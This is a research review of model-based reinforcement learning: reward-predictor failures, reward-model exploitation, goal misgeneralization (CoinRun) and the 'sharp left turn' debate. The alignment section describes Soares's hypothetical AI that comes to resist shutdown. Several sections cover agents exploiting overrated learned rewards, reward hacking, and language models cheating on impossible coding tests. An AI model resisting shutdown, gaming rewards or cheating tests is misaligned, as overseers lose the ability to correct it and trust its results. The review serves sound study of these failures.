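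This fits the idea that the policy had moved into states where the transition model was wrong. But in the edge-of-reach experiments, a penalty for unfamiliar states also seemed to suppress value errors that remained even with an exact model. Retraining the Cheetah policy in the true simulator, without the penalty, would help separate these explanations. If the decline remained, errors in MoSim couldn't be the only cause.

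Agrawal and colleagues came closer to isolating the dynamics, because their planners had no learned reward or value. None of these experiments compares errors in dynamics, reward and value under the same shift.

### An accurate model in an agent that fails

An agent can perform poorly despite having a good transition model. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) show how to recover transition probabilities from an agent's choices alone. Their method was accurate even for agents that failed completely at some goals. The conference version of the paper is titled *General agents need world models*.

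Their theorem concerns an agent that can pursue many goals in an environment with a finite number of states, all of which it can observe. A goal is a list of subgoals to achieve in order, and its depth is the number of subgoals. Suppose that for every goal of depth up to $n$, the agent succeeds at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent. Its choices then determine an estimate $\hat P$ of each transition probability $P$, with an error of at most

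$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P$ = 0.5 and $n$ = 101, the error is at most 0.07 if the agent is perfect. If the agent succeeds only a quarter as often as the best one, the limit doubles to 0.14. But there is no guarantee if the agent fails completely at even one of the goals the theorem requires.

The method estimates the probability that an action leads to a certain state by giving the agent a choice between two goals. The agent can bet that at most $k$ of $n$ attempts at the action will lead to that state, or that more than $k$ will, and its first move shows which it chose. If the true probability is 0.7 and there are 100 attempts, a perfect agent starts to prefer "at most $k$" when $k$ reaches 70, which gives an estimate of (70 − 0.5)/100 = 0.695. Richens and colleagues also prove that the method can't work for agents that only pursue goals one step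 ahead, because such an agent can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities.

They tested a simpler version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, training the agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee. The average error of the recovered probabilities still fell from 0.171 with 500 steps and the shallowest goals to 0.031 with 10,000 steps and deep goals.

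An agent with an accurate model can still fail at deep goals, which require many steps, because they magnify small errors. Suppose an attempt succeeds half the time, but the agent puts the probability at 0.48. It can choose between a goal that needs 100 successes in a row and one that needs 105 failures in a row. The first is 2⁵ = 32 times as likely, but the agent's estimate makes the second look better. Because of an error of 0.02 in the transition probability, the agent achieves its goal about 97 percent less often than the best agent would.

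This experiment is much narrower than the problem of an agent under distribution shift. The model-based agents each learned a model from their data and planned with it, so the researchers knew in advance that there was a model to recover. The random behaviour also provided broad coverage, since 10,000 steps over only 100 combinations of state and action give an average of 100 tries for each. But MuZero's data come mostly from actions it prefers, which may be why its model was so much worse away from them.

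The experiment also varied only the goals and kept the environment the same. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. For example, an agent may know how often two variables change together without knowing which causes the other. That is enough to plan in the original environment, but not to predict how an outside change to one variable will affect the other. The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

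In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue against expecting accuracy across the whole environment. They prove that a suboptimal policy that chooses actions from the current state and goal alone will exceed any fixed limit on its failure rate once the goals are deep enough. They therefore test transitions individually, using goals whose best possible success rate depends only on the transition being tested. They certify a transition if the agent's choices on these goals are consistent with its true probability. In a grid world much like the one used by Richens and colleagues, the error on certified transitions fell as the goals became deeper, while the error on the others stayed high at every depth.

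Part of this difference follows from the method, because certification uses the true probability to decide which transitions pass. A test in a 625-state maze gives more independent support. Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification. The agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When its task was to fetch the pen and write on the paper, it behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops.

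An agent can thus have an accurate model of one part of an environment and a poor model of another. Lu and colleagues make no claim about the model at transitions that fail certification, because behaviour alone can't show whether the agent has learned the wrong dynamics or is planning badly with the right ones.

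## Reward predictors that fail, and rewards that change

Few of the experiments with transition models measured the reward predictor separately, and a wrong reward prediction can have several explanations. Suppose a delivery robot gets a reward of 1 for each parcel, minus a small penalty for the energy it uses. If the reward rule stays the same but the robot predicts too small a penalty on wet floors, the predictor has failed to generalize. If the designers halve the reward for parcels to the top floor, the old prediction is out of date, and the robot has to correct it from new rewards. If they want the robot to water plants instead, it can't know this until it gets an instruction or a reward.

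Only the wrong energy penalty is a failure to generalize. The stale prediction reflects how well the agent updates, and a wrong guess about an unannounced task doesn't necessarily mean the predictor is faulty.

### How MBPO's predicted rewards collapsed

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, compared MBPO with soft actor-critic, the model-free algorithm it builds on. MBPO did better on six OpenAI Gym tasks. But on several tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a similar collection that uses the same physics engine, MBPO never improved on a random policy, although soft actor-critic did. Remedies for overestimated values, model error and networks that stop learning didn't close the gap, and the researchers concluded that it was fundamental.

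*A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) later traced most of these failures to two details of how MBPO trains its model. One is that each of MBPO's networks predicts the change in the state and the reward together, so the larger numbers dominate the training. Suppose a joint's velocity changes by 10 in a step and the reward is 0.5. With a squared-error loss, a 5 percent error in the velocity change adds 0.5² = 0.25 to the loss, as much as predicting a reward of 0. A humanoid robot has dozens of positions and velocities that all add to the loss, alongside a single reward.

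The researchers examined this on humanoid-stand, in which a simulated humanoid has to stand up. They trained MBPO's model on the stored experience of a successful soft actor-critic agent to rule out poor data from a poor policy, and used only one-step rollouts to rule out compounding errors. The stored data contained rewards well above zero, but the model's reward predictions clustered near zero.

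The agent then learned its value estimate mostly from these reward predictions, because the model generated 95 percent of the training data. If the true reward is 0.5 at every step and γ is 0.99, the true value is 50. With a reward of 0 in 95 percent of the updates and 0.5 in the rest, the average reward is 0.025 and the estimate settles near 2.5. The value error here comes from incorrect rewards, not from hallucinated values at simulated states. In live training, the value estimates stayed far too low and the policy stopped improving.

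To test the explanation, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil put all the targets on the same scale. For each number $y$ that the model predicts, they subtracted its mean μ in the stored data and divided by its standard deviation σ:

$$\tilde y = \frac{y-\mu}{\sigma}$$

The error in the predicted rewards dropped almost to zero on the stored data. In live training, the value estimates rose and MBPO improved on humanoid-stand for the first time, though it still did worse than soft actor-critic.

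The other cause was that MBPO predicts the change in the state instead of the next state itself. On humanoid-stand, this made the model report a much higher variance than on a Gym task where MBPO works, so the simulated steps were unreliable. Predicting the next state directly reduced the variance. The researchers then tested both repairs on the seven tasks where MBPO had failed:

| Model predicts | Targets on the same scale | Result |
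|---|---|---|
| Change in state | No | Close to a random policy |
| Change in state | Yes | Modest improvement |
| Next state | No | Close to a random policy |
| Next state | Yes | Better than soft actor-critic on five of seven tasks |

The two remaining tasks involve a hopping robot whose contact sensor jumps between values. Without that sensor, the repaired MBPO matched soft actor-critic on one of them. Two later versions of MBPO, which filter out or penalize uncertain simulated steps, also failed on humanoid-stand until they received the same repairs. Such a filter can't catch a wrong reward that the model predicts confidently.

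On humanoid-stand, the reward predictor therefore seems to have failed first, which led to the corrupted values. Rescaling also changes how the model learns the dynamics, so this evidence is less clean than an oracle substitution, which would supply the true rewards and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

The model mispredicted rewards in the data it was training on, so this result doesn't show how a well-trained reward predictor performs under distribution shift. The same family of methods can also fail when reward predictions are accurate, as in the edge-of-reach experiments, where the values grew without limit.

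### Rare rewards that Dreamer leaves out

A predictor can also miss a reward because it is rare and hard to time. Lee, Abbeel and Lee (2023), in *DreamSmooth*, studied DreamerV3 on tasks with large rewards at single moments, such as when a block first touches a bin. The camera image often doesn't show exactly when this happens. If the true reward is 1 at step 10 and the model predicts it at step 11, the squared errors at the two steps add up to 2. Predicting no reward at either step gives a total of only 1, so the model learns to leave the reward out.

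DreamSmooth spreads each reward over neighbouring steps before the model trains on it. If steps 9, 10 and 11 each have a reward of 1/3, a prediction that comes one step late is wrong by 1/3 at two steps, for a total squared error of 2/9. Predicting no reward at all gives an error of 3/9, so the model now does better by predicting the reward slightly late than by leaving it out.

Without smoothing, a simulated robot arm learned the first of its three tasks and then got stuck, and the model didn't reliably predict the reward for the second. A wheel loader, also without smoothing, often dropped its rocks outside the truck. Smoothing considerably improved the performance of both, and of a robot hand that turns a block. It helped with DreamerV3's default loss, which isn't squared error, and with two other losses.

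Lee and colleagues also tested other explanations. A larger reward network made almost no difference. Training more often on sequences that contained a reward helped, but the agent learned more slowly than with smoothing, so the rarity of the rewards was only part of the problem.

These results suggest that reward prediction was a bottleneck. But the agent learns its values from the smoothed rewards too, because it never receives the original ones. Some of the improvement may therefore come from easier value learning.

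Better detection of rewards didn't always lead to better play either. In the survival game Crafter, smoothing helped the model detect rewards for 15 of 19 achievements, but the agent did worse than ordinary DreamerV3 with two of the three smoothing methods. Those two methods spread rewards to earlier steps as well as later ones, so the model has to predict rewards before they arrive. Lee and colleagues suspect that this led it to predict many rewards that never came. Models trained on rewards spread only to later steps made fewer such false predictions.

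*When the World Model Lies* (Khassanov, 2026) describes a more extreme case of false rewards. In a maze with sparse rewards, DreamerV3 imagined rewards 50 times higher than the real ones, so its imagined returns were high even though it failed the task.

### Learned rewards that a new agent exploits

In the experiments with MBPO and Dreamer, the environment supplied a true reward at every step. For many goals, nobody can write down such a reward. Researchers can instead train a reward model on human judgements about which of two short clips of behaviour is better, and let the agent learn from the model's output. The usual assumption is that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 with probability

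$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the predicted rewards summed over each clip. If clip 1 scores 1 point more than clip 2, the probability is 73 percent.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) gave an early warning in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained agents on nine Atari games without access to the score. In most runs, a program judged clips of the agents' play by the true score, so the researchers could check the reward model against it. They then froze the reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch.

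In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than the agents that had trained alongside the reward model. Their predicted reward rose sharply while the game score fell, because they had found behaviour that the model overrated. When new judgements kept arriving during training, this exploitation didn't last, because they could correct the reward model as soon as the behaviour became common.

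The reward model failed to generalize. The games' scoring rules hadn't changed, but the new agents reached situations that the model's training data didn't cover well. The agents had no transition model, so errors in dynamics can't explain the result.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, looked for conditions that make such failures more likely. On HalfCheetah, they varied how long the original agent trained but kept the number of comparisons fixed. Longer training raised the original agent's true return but lowered that of new agents trained on the frozen reward model. After 8 million steps, most of the clips showed good behaviour, whereas after 1 million they covered good and bad behaviour more evenly. They suspect that the reward model overfits to good behaviour and gives poor guidance to a new agent, which starts out behaving randomly.

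They also tested the reward predictor in a small grid world, which isolates it better. The agent earns a reward for staying in an inside room and nothing in an outside room. They calculated a nearly optimal policy for each learned reward directly, so the test used no learned dynamics or learned value estimate. With a single reward network, some of the new policies did much better than the original agent, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing.

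The original agents had mostly stayed inside, so the reward networks had little data about the outside room, and some predicted high rewards there. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original agent. Averaging works if the networks make different mistakes. If the inside room earns 1, and one network predicts 3 for an outside cell while the other four predict 0, the average for that cell is 0.6, so the inside room remains the better choice.

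Averaging made little difference to the original agents' performance, so testing only those agents would not have revealed the problem. Longer training was harmful on HalfCheetah, but not clearly so in the grid worlds, and the failures in Atari may not have the same cause.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) presents a method that learns a correction to a hand-written reward function. Such functions can reward unintended behaviour. For example, a reward for average speed in traffic can lead automated cars to block a motorway's on-ramp. The method collects judgements of whether the agent's behaviour or a reference policy's is better, and mainly lowers the reward for the behaviour judged worse. On a set of tasks known for such exploits, it needed far fewer judgements than learning a reward from scratch.

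New agents mostly learned well from the repaired rewards, but on a glucose-monitoring task, longer training made the results worse. The designers had written the wrong reward for these tasks, so even a perfect predictor of that reward would mislead the agent. As in the other studies, a learned reward can look sound until an agent optimizes it for longer.

### A reward that changes in one place

When the true reward changes, the agent has to update its predictions. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi et al., 2022) uses a test called local change adaptation (LoCA), which resembles the experiments neuroscientists use to check whether people or rodents make decisions with a model.

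The environment has two goals, T1 and T2. At first, the reward is 4 at T1 and 2 at T2, and the agent trains throughout the environment. The reward at T1 then drops to 1. After the change, the agent starts every training episode in a zone around T1 that it can't leave, so it sees the new reward but never revisits T2. In the test, it starts from points all over the environment.

An agent passes if it now heads for T2 wherever that is the better choice. With γ = 0.9, a goal with twice the reward is worth up to six extra moves, so the best route changes for most starting points even though the reward has changed in only one place. The agent has already seen everything it needs, because the dynamics and the reward at T2 have not changed.

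Wan and colleagues first tested agents that store their models in tables. An agent that used its model to update the values of randomly chosen states passed, but a nearly identical agent that updated only the value of its current state failed. The second agent's model had the correct new reward, but its values for states far from T1 stayed out of date. A third agent also failed. Its model predicted two steps ahead, so its predictions depended on the old policy's choice of second action. MuZero had failed an earlier version of the test, which Wan and colleagues attribute partly to its updating values only along paths it has visited.

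They then tested DreamerV2 and PlaNet, a related agent that searches for actions with its learned model and has no value estimate. Both controlled a simulated two-part arm from camera images, with two targets in place of T1 and T2. Neither agent adapted, whether the researchers kept the experience from before the change or replaced it with 50 episodes of random behaviour.

Maps of DreamerV2's predicted rewards showed two different faults. When the agent kept its old experience, it continued to overestimate the reward at T1. A predictor trained on contradictory rewards with a squared-error loss predicts their average, so equal numbers of old and new visits to T1 give (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5, which is still more than the reward at T2. The new visits would have to outnumber the old ones by more than two to one before the prediction for T1 fell below T2's reward.

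When the researchers cleared the old experience, the predicted reward at T1 became correct, but the predictions elsewhere became completely wrong. Training only on new data from around T1 had overwritten what the network had learned about other areas, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. PlaNet's predictions showed similar problems.

The reward predictor therefore failed to update properly in both agents. PlaNet has no value estimate, so stale values can't explain its failure. But Wan and colleagues didn't map the errors in the transition models, which may have forgotten the rest of the environment too.

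A simpler agent with a linear model adapted almost perfectly on a different task. Its inputs shared few features, so learning about one place barely changed its predictions elsewhere. A version with neural networks still struggled to adapt, even with the best settings the researchers found.

*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) proposes deleting old experience only near the places the agent recently visited, and tests this on PlaNet and DreamerV2. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) uses separate models for different parts of the environment. In its tests, the ordinary versions of PlaNet and Dreamer again learned the original task almost perfectly but failed to adapt after the change.

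### New tasks with unknown rewards

In the LoCA tests, the agent had experienced the new reward. Other tests change the reward and measure performance before the agent can learn about the change. In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) tested MuZero this way and also in new environments where the reward rule stayed the same.

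The experiments with an unchanged reward used Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games that generate new levels automatically. The agents trained on 500 levels of each game and then played unseen ones. Scores run from 0 to 1. Some versions of MuZero had an extra training target that made the model learn more about the game than its rewards, values and policies.

| Agent | Score on unseen levels |
|---|---|
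| Q-learning without a model | 0.36 |
| Q-learning that trains a model but doesn't plan with it | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero, also reconstructing images | 0.57 |
| MuZero, also recognizing which future frame fits the present one | 0.63 |
| MuZero, also predicting its own future hidden states | 0.64 |

Images decoded from the hidden states suggest why the extra targets helped. In the game Chaser, ordinary MuZero kept precise information about the character's position only for the current step. With image reconstruction, it could also predict the position several steps ahead. These results support He and colleagues' suggestion that models with additional targets may generalize better. But the extra targets helped little when the agents trained on only 10 levels.

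The results were very different when the tasks changed. In Meta-World's ML-10 test, a simulated robot arm trains on ten tasks and is then tested on new ones with different reward functions. ML-45 uses 45 training tasks. The table shows success rates on the training tasks, and on the new tasks before and after 10 million steps of further training.

| Test | Agent | Training tasks | New tasks | New tasks after practice |
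|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-10 | Q-learning | 85.2% | 6.8% | 80.1% |
| ML-10 | MuZero | 97.6% | 26.5% | 94.1% |
| ML-10 | MuZero with image reconstruction | 97.8% | 25.0% | 97.5% |
| ML-45 | Q-learning | 55.9% | 10.8% | 78.1% |
| ML-45 | MuZero | 77.2% | 17.7% | 76.7% |
| ML-45 | MuZero with image reconstruction | 74.9% | 18.5% | 81.7% |

MuZero's success on ML-10 fell from 97.6 to 26.5 percent, and image reconstruction made practically no difference. An agent that sees an object for the first time may have no way to tell whether it should push the object or pick it up, so these results don't show that the dynamics generalized and the reward predictor didn't. If ten equally likely tasks looked the same at the start and required incompatible actions, even an agent with perfect knowledge of the dynamics would choose the right task only 10 percent of the time. Nobody has calculated the corresponding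 limit for Meta-World, where the objects partly indicate the task, so we can't tell how far below it MuZero's 26.5 percent lies.

Anand and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle may be the exploration needed to discover the new reward. They also give reasons to suspect the model. Its data came mostly from behaviour suited to the training tasks, and its training may have favoured features that mattered for those tasks. The new tasks also involve unfamiliar objects, which can cause errors in the learned dynamics. The agents reached high success rates after practice, so they could learn the tasks once they received the new rewards. But practice retrains every part of the agent, so these rates don't identify which part had failed.

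A better test would give the planner the new reward function and keep the learned dynamics fixed. If the agent still failed, errors in the reward predictor couldn't be the only cause. The test would also have to account for the value estimate, which predicts returns under the old rewards.

### A missing term in the planner's score

Sometimes the planner's score leaves out part of a known reward. In *Learning from World Feedback*, an ICML workshop paper, Wang (2026) studied a simulated robot that drives to a goal among eight fixed and four moving obstacles. The environment subtracts 5 points for a collision, but the basic planner scored plans mainly by how close they ended to the goal, with no term for collisions. The robot collided in 26 percent of episodes.

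Wang then added different risk terms to the score, without changing the world model or the planner's search. One was the model's own uncertainty. Another came from a small network trained on about 50,000 past steps to predict whether the next step would end in a collision. Two more used distances to the obstacles the robot had detected. The table shows the share of 200 episodes that ended in a collision, for a low and a high weight on the added term:

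| Added risk term | Weight 1 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% |
| Model uncertainty | 30% | 34% |
| Learned collision predictor | 16% | 14% |
| Predicted time to a collision | 12% | 11% |
| Smallest distance to an obstacle | 4% | 1% |

The collision predictor prevented almost half of the collisions. The uncertainty penalty seemed to cause more collisions, though chance may explain part of the increase from 52 to 68 episodes. Wang found almost no correlation between uncertainty and the robot's distance from an obstacle. Moving obstacles were easy to predict once the robot had detected them, so the model's uncertainty could be low on a path that led close to one.

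More accurate dynamics models didn't solve the problem either. In a separate comparison of four world models, the planner earned statistically equivalent rewards with three of them, even though their prediction errors differed by up to a factor of two. The fourth predicted more accurately than two of those three but led to more collisions than any of them.

The collision predictor's result is harder to interpret because Wang lists its inputs as the robot's own position, velocity and action, yet the obstacles are in new random places in every episode. The paper doesn't explain how the network could predict collisions so well without knowing where the obstacles are. The distance-based terms don't have this problem, and they reduced collisions even more. They support the narrower conclusion that the planner's score lacked something a more accurate world model couldn't supply.

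## The argument that world knowledge generalizes further than learned objectives

Wang's robot predicted its surroundings well enough but collided anyway, because its score had no term for collisions. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, worry about a similar failure on a larger scale. They argue that an AI's knowledge of the world will hold up in new conditions better than its learned objective, which is what the trained system in fact pursues. In short, the argument runs:

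1. Reality keeps correcting false beliefs about the world, because predictions and plans based on them fail.
2. Nothing comparable corrects an objective that fitted the training reward but differs from the intended one.
3. In new conditions, an agent can therefore stay competent while pursuing the wrong thing.

Suppose the delivery robot trained in an office where the addressee always sat nearest the door, and it learned to give each parcel to the nearest person. In a new office, it expects the lift to stop on the third floor. When the lift doesn't stop there, the robot corrects its belief and takes the ramp. But when it gives a parcel to the wrong person, the person takes it and the robot leaves, just as the robot predicted.

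A new reward could still reveal the mistake, so the second premise holds only if rewards have stopped or can't distinguish the two objectives. The first premise is also limited, because an agent corrects only the beliefs it tests. MuZero's model, for example, stayed inaccurate for actions the agent rarely took.

### From a possibility to a prediction

Informal discussions of the idea go back at least to 2016, according to *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives an early detailed account. The paper considers a trained network that runs its own search, for example by planning, and calls such a network a mesa-optimizer. Training selects the network by the designers' objective, but the network searches for whatever scores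 well on its own internal objective. Once training ends, its actions no longer depend on the designers' objective.

For example, suppose an agent trains in mazes where the doors are the only red objects, and it gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door. The goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" then give the same reward in every training maze, so training on more of these mazes can't distinguish them. In a test where the doors are blue and other objects are red, the agent may navigate skilfully to the red objects.

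Hubinger and colleagues wrote that an agent's capabilities "might generalize while its objective does not". They also compared training to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who care about other things and may choose not to have children. In a footnote, they warned that the analogy wouldn't survive close scrutiny.

Two writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies alignment, later made stronger claims. The phrase that reality "hits back" at false beliefs comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 list of dangers, *AGI Ruin*. That year, Nate Soares predicted in *A central AI alignment problem* that at some point an AI's abilities will start to generalize far beyond its training, but its alignment will not. He calls this the "sharp left turn".

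Soares argues that this happens because good capabilities form something like an attractor. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking, much as many ways of counting apples teach the same arithmetic. But these lessons don't determine what the system uses its abilities for, and no equally strong attractor pulls its goals towards what its designers want.

Soares also expects earlier alignment training to fail as a system becomes more capable. In one hypothetical example, a company successfully trains its AI to let certain characters remove it from games. As the AI becomes more capable, it recognizes that being shut down would interfere with almost any goal, and this incentive overrides its training.

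This prediction is hard to test in advance. Soares isn't reassured when a system answers moral questions correctly, because a system can learn what people want without adopting it as its objective. He admits that most of the early evidence his theory predicts has already appeared, and that people who still doubt it will therefore probably doubt it until it's too late.

One reader commented on the post that an AI might learn to do excellent science long before it pursues goals coherently enough to resist shutdown, even if both abilities have the same underlying structure. The reader's analogy was that matter and energy are equivalent, but harnessing huge amounts of energy didn't enable people to create huge amounts of matter.

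### The agent that ran past the coin

The experiment people cite most often for this argument is by Langosco and colleagues. It used CoinRun, a Procgen game in which a character runs and jumps through a level from left to right, avoiding enemies and obstacles. The only way to earn points is to reach the coin, which is worth 10. The coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the training levels, but in the test levels it was in a random place that the agent could reach.

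The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in new conditions even though its training reward was correct. The agent did not ignore the coin entirely, since it missed the coin less often than Langosco and colleagues estimated an agent would if the coin were invisible.

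Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20 percent of the level learned to find coins everywhere. Agents in a maze game, where a piece of cheese replaced the coin, needed more varied training. They kept heading for the upper right corner until the cheese appeared across quite a large region of the training mazes.

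Two further games produced other kinds of wrong goal:

- An agent that had learned to find a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time in 102 trials. Nothing in its training indicated whether the colour or the shape mattered.
- Another agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained with twice as many chests as keys. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

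To distinguish a wrong goal from plain incompetence, Langosco and colleagues require low reward and behaviour that looks goal-directed. For a trajectory τ, the second condition is

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

where the left side is the trajectory's probability under a mixture of agents that each pursue some reward, and the right side is its probability under a mixture of policies with no goal. In a small grid world, a policy that went to the goal's old position had a 99.99 percent probability of being an agent. One that got stuck when it started from a new place had a probability of about 7 percent. The calculation is impractical in larger environments, so for CoinRun the label depends on what the behaviour looks like.

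Langosco and colleagues trained the CoinRun agent with PPO, a model-free method. The agent consists of a policy (the actor) and a value estimate (the critic). They write that capabilities and goals "roughly correspond" to understanding the dynamics and the reward. But the agent has no separate transition model or reward predictor to test, so the experiment can't show which would have failed.

"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" reports separate tests of a CoinRun agent's actor and critic. On 950 images, the critic gave much higher values near the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. When the agent was allowed to pass through the end wall, the critic gave the highest value to the position just before the wall, but the actor kept moving right and went through it in all 114 cases. The two had apparently learned different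 wrong goals, "reach the wall" and "move right". PPO chooses actions without using the critic, so the critic's error wasn't the immediate cause of the behaviour.

The CoinRun test was also one-sided, because moving the coin changed which behaviour earned a reward but left jumping, enemies and obstacles as they were. If gravity had changed and the coin had stayed in place, the agent might have fallen into pits while pursuing the right goal. CoinRun therefore shows that an agent can stay competent while pursuing the wrong goal, but not that goals usually fail before competence.

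Rewards may not be the only way to correct a goal. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning in the changed levels without any information about rewards there, and reports that it correctly went for the coin. But its designers built it to extend concepts to new situations, so this doesn't show that ordinary agents correct their own goals.

### The case that objectives generalize further

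Beren Millidge reaches the opposite conclusion. Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, starts from a remark in a paper on language models, that a reward model usually generalizes better than the policy it trains. Millidge gives five reasons to think that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about:

- A reward model is often just a small network, or even a single layer, on top of a large model that does the difficult work. Language models also judge ethical questions in a way that isn't obviously worse than human judgement.
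- A judge that is unsure about an outcome can assume it's bad and generally do fine. An agent that is unsure how to act has to explore, and in the right way.
- Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and the same seems to be true of many other problems.
- People rarely suffer because they mistake a bad situation for a good one. More often, they don't know what they want or can't achieve it.
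- Young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they can get it.

Millidge adds that people discuss their values constantly, so a model trained on text learns about them almost for free.

The comparison with proofs assumes that the judge already has the right standard. A proof checker applies fixed rules, but an agent that has learned the wrong goal, such as reaching red objects, can also check perfectly whether it has met that goal. Caution under uncertainty helps only if the system recognizes when it's uncertain. Millidge acknowledges that small reward models can fail badly when a new agent optimizes against them, as the Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues showed. Millidge considers it trivial to make a model-based agent plan for a given objective, but admits to not completely understanding how to instil values in an agent that relies partly on learned habits.

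A related argument is that an objective can benefit from a better world model. Suppose an agent scores its plans by

$$\text{score}(\text{plan}) = \sum_s \hat P(s \mid \text{plan})\,U(s)$$

where $\hat P$ is the probability that its world model gives to an outcome $s$, and $U$ is its objective. If $U$ refers to something the model represents, such as coins, then a model that recognizes coins in unfamiliar places extends the objective to those places as well. Knowledge and objective would generalize together.

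This is a good reason to expect the right objective to generalize well once an agent has it. But a better $\hat P$ doesn't select the intended objective, because it helps with any $U$. An agent that pursues red objects also gets better at finding them. To use the learned model to set the intended objective, designers would have to find the right concept inside it and make the agent pursue that concept. The agent's stored values and habits may also go out of date whenever its model changes.

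Another comment on Soares's post applies this to the separate parts of a model-based agent. Evolution selected behaviour directly, whereas a model-based AI learns a world model and a reward function separately and derives its plans from them. The commenter expects alignment to generalize better in such a system, though "not nearly enough to solve the problem". Planning should generalize best, because the AI can test a plan in any situation its model can simulate. The reward function is a bigger problem, because human values are complicated and the data about them may contain systematic errors.

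### Two different questions

*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (Byrnes, 2025), a review of the debate, shows that the two sides are partly asking different questions. Optimists such as Millidge ask how far an objective can guide an AI that is already robustly motivated to be helpful or obedient. Byrnes gives the example of a person who has no idea how to make a devastating plague but is firmly against making one. People can therefore give an AI preferences about things nobody can do yet. Pessimists ask whether the AI is robustly motivated in the first place, and whether that motivation would survive everything the AI later discovers.

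An AI might correctly judge what its designers would want in thousands of unfamiliar situations and still pursue something else.

Byrnes is mainly concerned about changes that the AI itself creates. Humans propose ideas, select those that work and build on them without limit, which is how they invented science, contraception and video games. These inventions gave people options that hadn't existed when their desires evolved. The process works for any subject because experiments expose false ideas, though they can't show whether an outcome is good.

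Byrnes's argument resembles the argument from evolution, but he considers evolution a poor analogy for training an AI and replaces it with a fictional designer called Ev. A hundred thousand years ago, Ev gives humans a learning algorithm and some innate drives, such as a liking for sweet food, so that they will pass on their genes. The design works well in Africa at the time. Ev then leaves, and returns to find ice cream, fentanyl and people who take drugs to suppress their innate hunger.

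Other writers point out that humans are still numerous and still want children, so Ev could be quite satisfied. Byrnes replies that this depends on what we imagine Ev wanted. Either way, Ev would have been surprised, even after designing every drive and testing the result.

Future designers could have advantages that Ev lacked, and Byrnes considers three reasons for optimism:

- **Humans might stay involved in every step,** so that they could clarify their wishes after each discovery. Byrnes doubts that this will last as AIs become able to work independently.
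- **The AI's good motives might persist.** Byrnes regards this as neither the default outcome nor hopeless, and thinks it depends on the training method.
- **Designers might give the AI an explicit goal and inspect its internal workings.** Byrnes leans towards pessimism here because the goal would have to survive an unlimited series of new ideas and options.

A reader objected that language models receive a far more detailed description of human values than Ev's crude drives, and that gradual progress lets developers fix problems in each generation. Byrnes answered that the models of the time had improved because people gave them more data and better training, not because they had built up new knowledge on their own. In Byrnes's view, observing such models can't settle the question. This makes the pessimistic case difficult to refute, because the success of existing models isn't decisive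 evidence against it.

### Evidence from language models in 2026

OpenAI studied the narrower question of whether training a language model to behave well in some situations improves its behaviour in others. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) generated conversations that test 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in 12 fields such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation had criteria for a good response. They replaced 5 percent of one model's usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations and compared that model with one trained for the same amount on the usual data alone.

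| Conversations added | Tests | Tests with a better score | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fields | 53 on alignment, safety and health | 44 | +9.1 points |
| All fields | 16 of these 53, based on real use | 14 | +3.6 points |
| Health only | 19 on other subjects | 17 | +11.3 points |

The health result is the most relevant to the argument. After health conversations were added to training, the score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400 on a test of impossible programming tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating. A model trained without any health or science conversations also improved on health tests.

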